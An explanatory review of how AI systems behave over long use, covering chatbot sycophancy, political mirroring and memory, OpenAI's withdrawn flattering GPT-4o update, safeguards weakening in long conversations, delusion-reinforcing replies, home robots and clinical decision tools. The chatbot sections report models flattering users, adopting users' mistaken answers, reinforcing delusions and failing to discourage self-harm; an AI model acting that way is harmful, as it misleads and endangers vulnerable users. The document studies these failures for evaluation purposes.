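The team asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain a possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. Students rated how closely each explanation matched their own political views, from 1 to 4. Without the conversation transcript, the average rating was 2.64 for Claude and 3.22 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding the transcript raised Claude's average by 0.18 and lowered GPT 4.1 Mini's by 0.04, but neither change was significant.

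Mirroring increased only when the model could work out a student's politics. The researchers had each model guess the student's views from the transcript, and the student rated the guess's accuracy. Claude's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 45% of students, and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71%. Students rated the model's explanations closer to their own views when its guess was very accurate than when it declined to guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

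The study compares models given a full conversation history with models given none, so it can't show how quickly sycophancy builds up. Jain and colleagues expect mirroring to be stronger over longer periods. They could test this by giving the models each transcript as it stood on day 3, day 7 and day 14. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain said that involving people in evaluations is expensive but can reveal new insights.

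### What a memory system keeps

Stored memories can cause more sycophancy than the conversations they come from. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) had language models write short conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. They then asked a model a related question that it had answered correctly without any history, and counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer.

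On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation. With memories extracted by Mem0, a commercial memory system, it switched 41.2% of the time. The rise was much smaller on science and medical questions, from 1.1% to 3.5%.

A memory system may leave out the assistant's objections, which a transcript would include. Suppose a man says it's fine to read his partner's messages if he suspects an affair, and the assistant explains why it isn't. The memory system might save only that he considers it fine. In the moral tests with Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% if the user accepted the criticism.

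Memories can also improve answers. When the user was right and the model was wrong at first, stored memories led it to the correct answer in 72–87% of moral cases. Bensal and colleagues, of the AI company Writer, therefore suggest also saving the assistant's side of the conversation, or a summary of the whole exchange. Their conversations were synthetic and had at most four turns per speaker, so the figures don't show how often this happens to real users. *PersistBench* (2026) includes a related problem, in which a memory records that the user is an expert and the model then defers to the user's incorrect opinion.

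### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. By 27 April the company could tell something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

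Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive responses.

This failure appeared within days of ordinary use, and a test with a few of the Reddit dilemmas might have caught it in ten minutes. A longer trial with the same measures could have missed it, since people may keep giving good ratings to answers that flatter them. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

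### Safeguards that weaken with length

Four months later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For instance, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

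In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of conversation length using real chat logs from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave these histories to other models and scored each model's next reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the usual history of up to 20 messages, and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added.

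Some of this increase could come from the choice of conversations, because only people with very long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add. But when the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, they estimated that every 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusion-related replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy in this analysis.

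A long history can also make a model safer. Nicholls and colleagues tested five models at three points in a 116-turn conversation between GPT-5 and a researcher playing a man who comes to believe reality is a simulation. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to respond worse as the history grew, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. A longer history gives a model both more delusional material to imitate and more evidence that the user is unwell. A test without history could therefore underestimate the danger of one model and the safety of another.

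OpenAI has since tried to use that evidence. In May 2026 it described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can use in later conversations (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation. They are for requests that look harmless on their own but not in light of something the user wrote the previous week.

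In OpenAI's internal tests, the rate of safe responses in long single conversations rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the increases were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests used conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, and the work does not yet cover delusions or sycophancy.

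### Newer models and a scripted month

Some newer models handle these conversations much better. In Moore and colleagues' tests, about 50% of GPT-4o's replies showed delusion-related behaviour, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Fewer than 1% of GPT-5.4's replies helped with harm. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

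The improvement is uneven, though. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 32.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 64.1%. A model can also improve in one respect but not in another. A full transcript or profile had no significant effect on GPT-5.1's sycophancy in Jain and colleagues' study, yet its successor, GPT-5.2, switched to the user's wrong moral answer in 41.2% of cases with Mem0.

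Scripted conversations can reveal part of the problem without a long trial. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues wrote 30 messages from an imaginary man, stressed, isolated and short of sleep, who slowly develops psychotic beliefs. They sent one message a day to each of 15 models. Four trained psychology students judged when each model began to describe his experiences as a possible mental health problem.

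Claude Haiku 4.5 began to recognise the problem on day 3, when the man's experiences were still mild, and the researchers considered this premature. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised it on day 5, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4, and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5 never did. Recognising the problem did not always lead to protective advice, since neither version of GPT-5.1 ever suggested that the man take a break from the chatbot.

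A test that stopped after a week would have grouped GPT-4o with the four models that never recognised the problem. But the later messages were also more alarming, so the delays don't show that a long history impaired the models' judgement. Sending the day-22 message to GPT-4o in an empty conversation would have tested that.

The man's messages also stayed the same whatever the model replied. A real person might sleep after good advice on day 5, or stop talking to friends after bad advice. Moore and colleagues' tests have a similar limit, because they score each new reply and then continue with the original conversation.

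### The same model in two interfaces

Researchers usually test a chatbot through its API, which lets their software send messages straight to the model. Most people use an app or website, where the developer may add instructions, filters and other features. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user in 56 20-turn conversations that began with topics such as conspiracy theories or signs of mania. For the ChatGPT website, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

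Two people graded each reply. They rated the strength of each harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, from 1 to 3, and did the same for protective behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. The table shows the average total per reply.

| Model and interface | Harmful behaviour | Protective behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, programming interface | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
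| GPT-5, programming interface | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o looked much worse through the programming interface than on the website, although OpenAI provides these versions so that developers can test the models used in ChatGPT. GPT-5 looked slightly better through the programming interface, but with 14 conversations in each condition, chance could explain the difference. On the website, GPT-5 showed less than a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o.

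On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less after that, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. A five-turn test would have favoured GPT-4o, even though a user who is getting worse needs the suggestion more at the end.

### How long a score stays valid

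Kirgis and colleagues ran their programming-interface tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with those of Spiral-Bench, an earlier benchmark that had used the same 14 opening messages in mid-August. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. By October it showed more protective than harmful behaviour, under the same name and through the same interface. GPT-4o's results had hardly changed, so differences in how the two teams ran the test are unlikely to explain the change in GPT-5.

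The name "gpt-5-chat-latest" refers to whichever version ChatGPT is currently using. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to improve its responses to people in distress, according to the company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October. The update may well have caused the reversal, but neither document establishes this.

The model answering a user can change within a conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that may switch to another model for a single sensitive message, according to a statement by its head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, quoted in Willison (2025). Kirgis and colleagues found no indication of this switching through the programming interface.

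A test score therefore describes one version of a model, in one interface, on one date. Anyone relying on the August score in October would have judged GPT-5 far too harshly, and a good score could go out of date just as quickly. Researchers can make a test easier to repeat by requesting a dated version that stays fixed, but the public may be using a different version by then.

Updates also make the results of long trials harder to interpret. Suppose a two-month study of ChatGPT had begun in mid-August 2025, and the chatbot started to challenge participants more often in the last two weeks. The researchers might have attributed this to the participants' long chat histories when the real cause was the October update. They could tell the two causes apart by sending the same test conversations from new accounts every week. If the answers to those changed too, an update would be the likely cause,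 whereas the histories would be the better explanation if only the participants' chatbots had changed.

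## Robots and voice assistants kept at home

A home robot needs space, power and a wireless connection, and anyone in the household can use it or ignore it. Researchers placed robots in homes for months at a time well before today's language models, and much of their research is about why people stop using the robots.

### Ratings that fell and then rose

In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk put 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months. The robot, Karotz, was a 30-centimetre rabbit with movable ears and a light in its belly. It read out the news and weather, played the radio, gave reminders and spoke random phrases to seem more alive. People's ratings of it fell at first and later rose. The researchers consider this consistent with the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like something more as it becomes familiar.

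The team collected data at six points and interviewed 21 of the participants in depth. The figures in the table come from *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2018). The last two columns show what share of people's descriptions was about exploring the robot or having got used to it.

| Time of interview | People interviewed | Exploring the robot | Being used to it |
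|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks before arrival | 21 | 0% | 0% |
| Day of arrival | 21 | 13% | 1% |
| 2 weeks after | 18 | 21% | 2% |
| 1 month after | 17 | 15% | 13% |
| 2 months after | 13 | 7% | 21% |
| 6 months after | 7 | 1% | 22% |

Dropout could also explain the rise in ratings, because the average goes up when dissatisfied people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. De Graaf and colleagues point out that the people who had rejected Karotz had dropped out by the two-month interviews, and that those who remained were more positive about its benefits. Comparing early and late ratings from only the people who stayed to the end would show whether they had come to like Karotz more.

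A one-week study would mostly have recorded curiosity, since people were still exploring the robot after two weeks. After a month, most participants said the novelty had begun to fade. If their ratings were also low by then, a one-month study would have suggested further decline and missed the recovery. It would also have led to an overestimate of how many people would stay, because 17 of the 21 were still giving interviews at one month but only seven at six months.

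People's reasons for no longer using a home robot changed over time. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017), in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, conclude that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over, and useful for them to keep using it. Early on, one woman couldn't get the robot, Karotz, to give her the weather forecast. Participants also had to use English or German, because it did not speak Dutch. By six months, some participants were bored with it. A student who had tried most of the programs said the robot was more like a toy.

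Most of the seven people still giving interviews at six months valued the robot's company more than its usefulness. But according to de Graaf's doctoral thesis, *Living with robots* (2015), people who had not yet lived with a robot were more willing to accept one they expected to be less sociable. A developer who relied on a survey of future buyers might therefore have removed what the most loyal users liked best. Those seven may be unusual, though, because most people who liked the talking rabbit less had probably dropped out.

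### Fading use and settled routines

A robotic vacuum cleaner has an obvious use, so it can show what happens when novelty fades but the device still does its job. *Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010) describes how 30 households got used to a Roomba over six months. Before it arrived, every household planned to run it throughout the home. After the first run, people's ratings of its intelligence rose from 3.6 to 4.0 out of 7, and their emotional attachment rose from 3.9 to 4.4. Ratings of its usefulness rose less, and that change was not statistically significant. A single session would have shown that people found the robot more endearing than they had expected, but not whether they would keep cleaning with it.

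For about a month, people ran the Roomba more often than their floors required. Nineteen households talked to it early on, and 12 still did at six months. By then, people tended to clean one room at a time and routinely folded rugs and cleared away wires first. A log of running time would probably have shown a decline after the first month, even in homes where the robot had become part of the regular housework. Falling use can therefore mean that people have learned how often they need to use a device.

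Unlike a robot vacuum, a companion robot produces no visible result, such as a clean floor, to show that it is still useful. *Off Script* (Michaelis, Cagiltay and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study in which people kept Vector, a small companion robot, for six months. They had become attached to it by two weeks, but the attachment later diminished, which a two-week trial would have missed. Michaelis and colleagues attribute fading use in such studies to a lack of interesting functions, disappointing abilities such as speech, and behaviour that families find annoying.

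Continued use can also be a misleading sign of enthusiasm. Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park (2022), in *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage*, studied older adults who hosted a social robot for between one and twelve months. They compared usage logs with the hosts' own accounts and found that guilt, among other things, affected use. A man who greets the robot every morning because he feels bad about ignoring it would look like an enthusiastic user in the logs. *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024) studied 321 children aged eight and nine who had a Cozmo robot at home. It also combined two kinds of evidence, self-reports and observation, because it was unclear how much the choice of measure affects the findings.

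Users could exhaust these robots' limited set of functions and phrases. A language model can produce a new reply every time and refer back to earlier ones, which should delay that kind of boredom. It may not prevent the boredom, since people in Kirk and colleagues' trial still found the warm chatbots slightly less engaging as the month went on. A robot with a language model also needs a charged battery and a working connection, as the earlier robots did.

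### Network, charging and docking faults

One household was satisfied with its Roomba's cleaning but gave the robot up after five months because of frequent technical failures. A trial of one or two months might have counted that household as a success. Other owners had trouble getting the robot to start or return to its charging dock, often because they had not cleaned it properly. Some left its cleaning brush next to their keys as a reminder. Hiding the robot behind a sofa made the room look better, but then people forgot to use it.

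Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, tested a newer robot system in a laboratory and at home. Blossom, a small robot, worked with a website to guide anxious students through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Some exercises were conversations generated by a language model. In the laboratory, 103 people each completed three exercises in a session of about 90 minutes. Four others took the robot home for six weeks and were asked to do four exercises a week.

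A few laboratory participants noticed that the website sometimes showed the robot, Blossom, as still talking after it had finished. At home, all four users had technical problems. Sessions failed to save, finished activities appeared as unfinished, Blossom's speech cut out, and the robot sometimes failed to connect or turn on. Some users had to repeat activities or enter information again.

The home trial revealed a wider range of faults even though it involved less use. It called for 96 exercises in total, while the laboratory participants completed 309. But the home users had to keep the robot charged, rely on their own wireless networks and carry saved work over from one day to the next. Researchers could simulate some of this in a laboratory by cutting the connection halfway through an exercise and asking people to resume it the next day.

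The system's usability score was nevertheless higher at home, at 87.5 out of 100 compared with 78.9 in the laboratory. Only three of the four home users completed the questionnaire, after two weeks, and it measured how easy the system seemed to use, not how often it worked. One user found the website easy once the initial technical problems had been solved.

### A week with a dementia robot

Kian and colleagues' home users were aged 23 to 27. Connection and interface problems can be much harder for someone with dementia to overcome. In *Co-STAR* (2026), Akinrintoyo and Salomons report on nine people with dementia, aged about 80 on average, who each had a robot at home for a week. The robot sat in a case with a tablet and led a daily 30-minute session of activities such as completing proverbs and talking about famous places. The researchers had previously tested the system in 30-minute sessions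 with people with dementia and care professionals.

Participants completed 31 sessions on 26 of the 63 days when the robots were in their homes. They missed the other 37 days for the following reasons:

| Reason | Missed sessions |
|---|---|
| No caregiver available | 10 |
| Technical failure | 8 |
| Loss of interest | 7 |
| Trouble with the interface | 6 |
| Other priorities | 6 |

Akinrintoyo and Salomons conclude that technical problems often limited use more than a lack of motivation did. Technical failures account for only one more missed session than loss of interest, but counting trouble with the interface as a technical problem widens the gap to 14 to 7. Also counting other priorities as a lack of motivation narrows it to 14 to 13. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on how we group the reasons.

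The absence of a caregiver was the largest cause, and this was partly a design problem. One woman, whom the researchers call Esther, couldn't swipe to unlock the tablet. Priscilla relied on her daughter to operate the system and missed two days when her daughter was away. Henry, aged 98, lived alone with only occasional visits from his children, and he completed no sessions. In a 30-minute test, a professional would have been there to help all three.

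People who lived with a partner or relative completed an average of 4.3 sessions, compared with 2.8 for those who lived alone. But Gideon, who lived with a partner, completed eight without needing help. Without him, the first average falls to 3.0, so the difference is weak evidence that living with someone increases use. Priscilla's and Henry's experiences are better evidence that some people depend on a caregiver.

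Six of the nine participants completed at least two sessions in the week. In an earlier trial, where caregivers led the same kind of therapy, only 40% of pairs managed two a week. This comparison favours the robot, because its users had a new device for a single week, while families in the earlier trial had to keep the programme going. The researchers also asked the robot's users for seven sessions a week, compared with three in the earlier trial.

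### Speech the system could not follow

A voice assistant doesn't have to be unlocked like a tablet, but it does have to recognize what the user says. *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) followed an Italian woman with Down syndrome who used Amazon's voice assistant at home for nine months. She had given up on a tablet because its menus and icons were too difficult. She generally used Alexa 600 to 850 times a month, mostly for music, except in August, when the device was switched off. Her use did not decline over the nine months.

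At first she had trouble with the name "Alexa" and said "Alessa". Over time she found ways of speaking that worked, and the share of commands she had to repeat fell from about 20% to under 10%. Her commands also succeeded more often, which suggests that she wasn't just avoiding the difficult ones. Amazon may also have improved the speech recognition during those months. Playing her early recordings to the later version of Alexa would show how much of the improvement came from the software.

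Some problems persisted. She could say everyday Italian words such as "basta" instead of "stop", but one function required the word for "notification", which she didn't normally use. Alexa also sometimes failed to hear her over the loud music she liked.

Another problem appeared only after she had grown confident with the device. In the early months she mostly gave single commands, which Alexa could handle separately. Later she began to ask follow-up questions. After hearing what was on television that evening, for example, she might ask why a certain programme was not listed. Alexa often could not connect this with its previous answer and replied that it didn't understand. A tester could have found this limitation at the start, in a minute, by asking two related questions, but the long trial showed that this user would come to need follow-up questions.

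Senette interprets this as a gradual change from giving commands to having conversations, but the counts support that only weakly. Greetings, small talk and similar exchanges made up about 10–16% of her interactions each month, and the slight upward trend was not statistically significant. Her follow-up questions may have changed more than the amount of small talk did.

The reminders worked well throughout. The participant carried out the task after about 95% of 1,350 prompts and took her medication after all 270 medication reminders. Before Alexa, when her caregiver did most of the reminding, she took it about half the time, by the caregiver's estimate. Because that figure is an estimate and the later ones were observed during a study, the true improvement may be smaller. The study had only one participant, so its results can't show how often other people would benefit.

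Newer assistants that use language models, such as Alexa+ and Google's Gemini, can keep track of a conversation over several turns. They should handle the television question much better and may also accept more phrasings of the same request. Senette notes that there is still little evidence about how well they work for people with Down syndrome. The next trial would also need to check the answers for accuracy, because an assistant can interpret a question correctly and still name a television programme that doesn't exist.

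### Uses nobody planned

A device kept at home can draw in people other than its intended user, although designers often assume that it will have one user and one purpose. Michaelis and colleagues programmed a robot to listen to a child aged 10 to 12 read aloud and to comment on the book, then placed it in family homes for four weeks. The 160 video recordings they studied, from six of the families, show parents and siblings coming to listen or joining in. Children also disagreed with the robot or deflected its remarks when it suggested that they resembled scientists.

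The researchers chose those six families partly because they had used the robot in unexpected ways, so the recordings can't show how common such uses are. They do suggest that designers should test what happens when siblings share the robot, which recognised its reader from a tag on the child's journal. If a brother borrowed the journal, the robot would presumably save his reading under his sister's name and later refer to books she had never read. The woman in Senette's study had a similar worry, that relatives would change "my Alexa" by talking to it.

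Roomba owners drove the robot across a pool table, ran it in a van and took it on holiday. Some parents let children run it as a reward for finishing their homework. In one home the robot broke a full-length mirror, and in others it damaged furniture. People initially tolerated these accidents as part of the robot's learning, but they also rearranged their homes to prevent them. One household cut the tassels off a rug. In a trial that counted only accidents, the robot would seem to improve, largely because its owners had changed their homes.

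Unplanned use can also help people. During a session with the dementia robot, a man called Ray mentioned that he had once ridden a motorbike, something his daughter had never known. Akinrintoyo and Salomons recommend designing such robots for two or more people from the start.

### Humanoids and their remote operators

Companies are now bringing humanoid robots into homes, where they will face many of the same problems while handling breakable objects. In September 2026, the developer Figure reported that its robots had completed 56% of attempts at household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The tasks were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed, and an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour succeeded 9% of the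 time.

These short evaluations in real homes tested whether the robots could cope with new rooms and furniture, but the robots didn't stay with the residents. A robot that made a bed every day with the success rate measured in these tests would fail about 13 times in a 30-day month. The failures would probably not be spread evenly across homes, since a robot that can't handle one family's duvet may fail there every morning. Only a longer stay would show whether residents fix the bed themselves, change their bedding or stop asking the robot to make it.

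Remote human help makes a robot's own performance harder to judge. 1X offers its humanoid, NEO, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026) reports in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that operators will control it at first, raising doubts about privacy, because it can't yet work fully autonomously. In October 2026 the Russian magazine Computerra described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. NEO's hands have tactile sensing and force control, but Vargas (2026) argues in *Home robots can already walk* that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

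When an operator helps control a home robot, the relevant measure is how much of each task the operator performs. Suppose a humanoid folds a family's laundry successfully throughout a six-month trial, while the operator's share of the movements falls from 90% to 30%. The robot has improved a great deal, although the family sees no difference in the laundry. If the operator's share stays at 90% and the work gets faster, the operator may just have had more practice. A useful trial would record each intervention, how long it lasted and what would have happened without it. It would also include busy periods, because waiting for an operator could become a problem if many robots need help at once, as happened with Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout.

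### When giving up is a sensible choice

Whether abandonment counts as a failure depends on what the person wanted and what stopped them. The Roomba clearly failed the household that liked the cleaning but gave up because of repeated faults. A system also clearly fails when someone misses a therapy session they wanted to join because they can't unlock the tablet. Another Roomba owner had said in advance that he would rather not use a robot if he had to clear the floor for it. He tried it a few times, found that he did have to, and stopped. That was a sensible choice for him, although the manufacturer might still want a robot that could cope with clutter.

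Boredom is also usually a good reason to stop using a companion robot. Someone who has heard all of Karotz's phrases loses little by unplugging it. Losing interest is still a commercial failure if the company promised lasting companionship, and a more serious failure if the person had come to rely on the robot for medication reminders.

Counting sessions doesn't distinguish people who had little interest in a robot from people whose circumstances kept them from using it. Four of the nine participants in the dementia study asked to keep the robot for longer, and two of them, Georgia and Benjamin, had completed only one session each. Benjamin's robot kept losing its internet connection. Georgia's grandchildren were staying with her, and she had expected to have the robot for a month, so she asked to use it again once they were back at school. A one-week trial records her as a light user, even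 though she may only have been busy that week.

Caregivers and users may also disagree. Julia lost interest in the robot and worried about her privacy, but her partner wanted to keep it. If he had persuaded her to continue, she would have completed more sessions without the robot suiting her any better.

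## AI in clinics, care homes and nurseries

In a clinic, care home or nursery, the operators of an AI system are usually staff with other work to do, and the system is meant to help patients, residents or children. Even an accurate model can fail to help them if the workflow around it is poor. For example, software might correctly warn that a drug dose is dangerous, but only after the patient has left for the pharmacy. Staff may also lose skills, so a doctor who has used the software every day for a year may perform worse when it is unavailable than before they started using it. Testing the model on stored records can't detect either problem.

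### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, and the damage can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, only 200 of them retinal specialists. Google developed a deep-learning system to find signs of this damage in photographs of the retina.

The system had already passed a large test on stored photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compares its grades for 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme with those of an international panel of specialists. Algorithms of this kind had reached over 90% sensitivity (the share of diseased cases they flag) and over 90% specificity (the share of healthy cases they clear). But every image in the Thai test was gradable (clear enough to judge).

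Clinics also produce some images that an AI system cannot grade. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. The clinics were in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Some rooms were too bright for a clear photograph of the retina, and the system rejected images it could not grade. Slow connections delayed results, and a referral could mean a long journey for the patient.

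Rejecting an unclear image is a sensible safeguard because the blur may hide disease, but it leaves the nurse and the patient to deal with the problem. Suppose 100 people with the disease come to a clinic, and the system detects 95% of cases in gradable photographs. If it rejects a fifth of their photographs, it will detect 76 cases. The other 20 patients will need an examination elsewhere, and if half of them don't go, the programme will find at most 86 of the 100 cases, even though the model's measured sensitivity is still 95%.

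Few of these problems take weeks to develop. A tester could have found the lighting problem on the first morning by taking the camera to an ordinary clinic. Studying patients' journeys to the hospital does take time, because a clinic learns only later who went. In NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, Beede said that developers should evaluate such tools in real clinics before deploying them widely.

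*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a better result from a later study in Thailand, where a deep-learning system performed about as well as retinal specialists during live screening. When the system flagged a patient, it was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the specialists who reviewed the images. The uncertainty intervals around these figures overlap widely, so they don't clearly show that the software was better. The researchers still warned that anyone introducing such a system on a large scale must take clinic conditions and workflows into account.

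Other researchers have since avoided selecting patients in advance. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes an evaluation of another system, EyeArt, in 30,000 consecutive patients at three British screening centres, so the difficult eyes stayed in the sample.

### Alerts that clinicians left unanswered

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In February 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic medical record. A clinician could press a button to get a language model's comments on the visit.

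Penda's quality team checked the comments in 100 randomly chosen cases and rated 85 good or outstanding, 14 neutral and none harmful. One case had too little information to judge. These results were encouraging as a short evaluation of the model, but *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

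In the second version, the software automatically sent the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever a clinician finished a part of the record, such as the patient's history or the diagnosis. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell marked advice that the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still made the decision.

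From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The software ran silently for the other half, so researchers could see which alerts would have appeared. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, though their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

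The main measure of clinicians' response was the share of visits "left in red", in which the software's last check of at least one part of the record still produced a red alert. At the start, this share was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly more likely to resolve them than those who couldn't.

When Penda's staff watched clinicians at work, they found a fault that earlier testing had missed. When many clinicians used the tool at once, it slowed down so much that its responses often came after the decision had been made. Engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after sending the patient for medicine, so even a fast alert came too late. Penda coached them to write them during the visit.

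In March, Penda began a more active campaign. Colleagues who used the tool well explained its strengths and limits, and managers showed clinicians how their red-alert rates compared with their peers'. The share left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

The researchers had 108 physicians review the notes from 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors than those without it.

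| Type of error | February, during induction | March and April, with active support |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% fewer | 31.8% fewer |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% fewer | 10.3% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer | 16.0% fewer |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer | 12.7% fewer |

A trial that stopped after the first month would have found no clear effect on diagnosis or treatment. It is harder to tell how much of the later improvement came from coaching, because Penda was also speeding up the software and refining its alerts in February. Chance may also have contributed, since the difference in treatment errors between the two periods is only about 1.8 times its standard error.

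The 12.7% reduction in treatment errors is relative. Judging from the published ratios, the physicians reviewing the notes found these errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Missing patient advice or a missing follow-up plan counted as an error, and the reviewers could judge only what the clinician had written down. By the end of the study, notes were about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who had always told patients when to return, but now also recorded it, would appear to have made fewer errors. Two physicians reading the same notes often disagreed about whether they contained an error.

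One of the deaths that Penda reviewed shows how a correct alert can fail to help. During the first month, an infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The software produced several red alerts recommending another check of the child's breathing and oxygen treatment, which a test of the model would have counted as a success. But red alerts did not appear reliably at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

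### Better notes, but no clear change in patients' recovery

Patients' recovery is a more demanding test of the tool than the quality of the notes. In the first study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said a week later that they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

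*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later, larger study of recovery. The study enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

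The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% in the other. If Zimmerman's patients were more likely to stay ill whoever treated them, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

Independent reviewers again preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool, and the odds that a recorded treatment plan was appropriate were 71% higher in that group. Better plans may have had little room to improve recovery, since about 98% of patients in each group avoided treatment failure. A cold usually clears up in two weeks with or without an unnecessary antibiotic, and untreated high blood pressure may cause no visible harm for years. Agweyu and colleagues say a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences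 in deaths and hospital admissions.

Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and judged the tool's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. No serious adverse event among the 4,693 patients appeared to result from the tool, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,560.

Clinicians followed the red-alert advice fully in 20% of those cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinicians' decision was justified in only 28% of them. This trial added no incentives to use the tool because the researchers wanted to study it under routine conditions. Stronger support might have produced a larger effect on patients, though neither study tested that directly.

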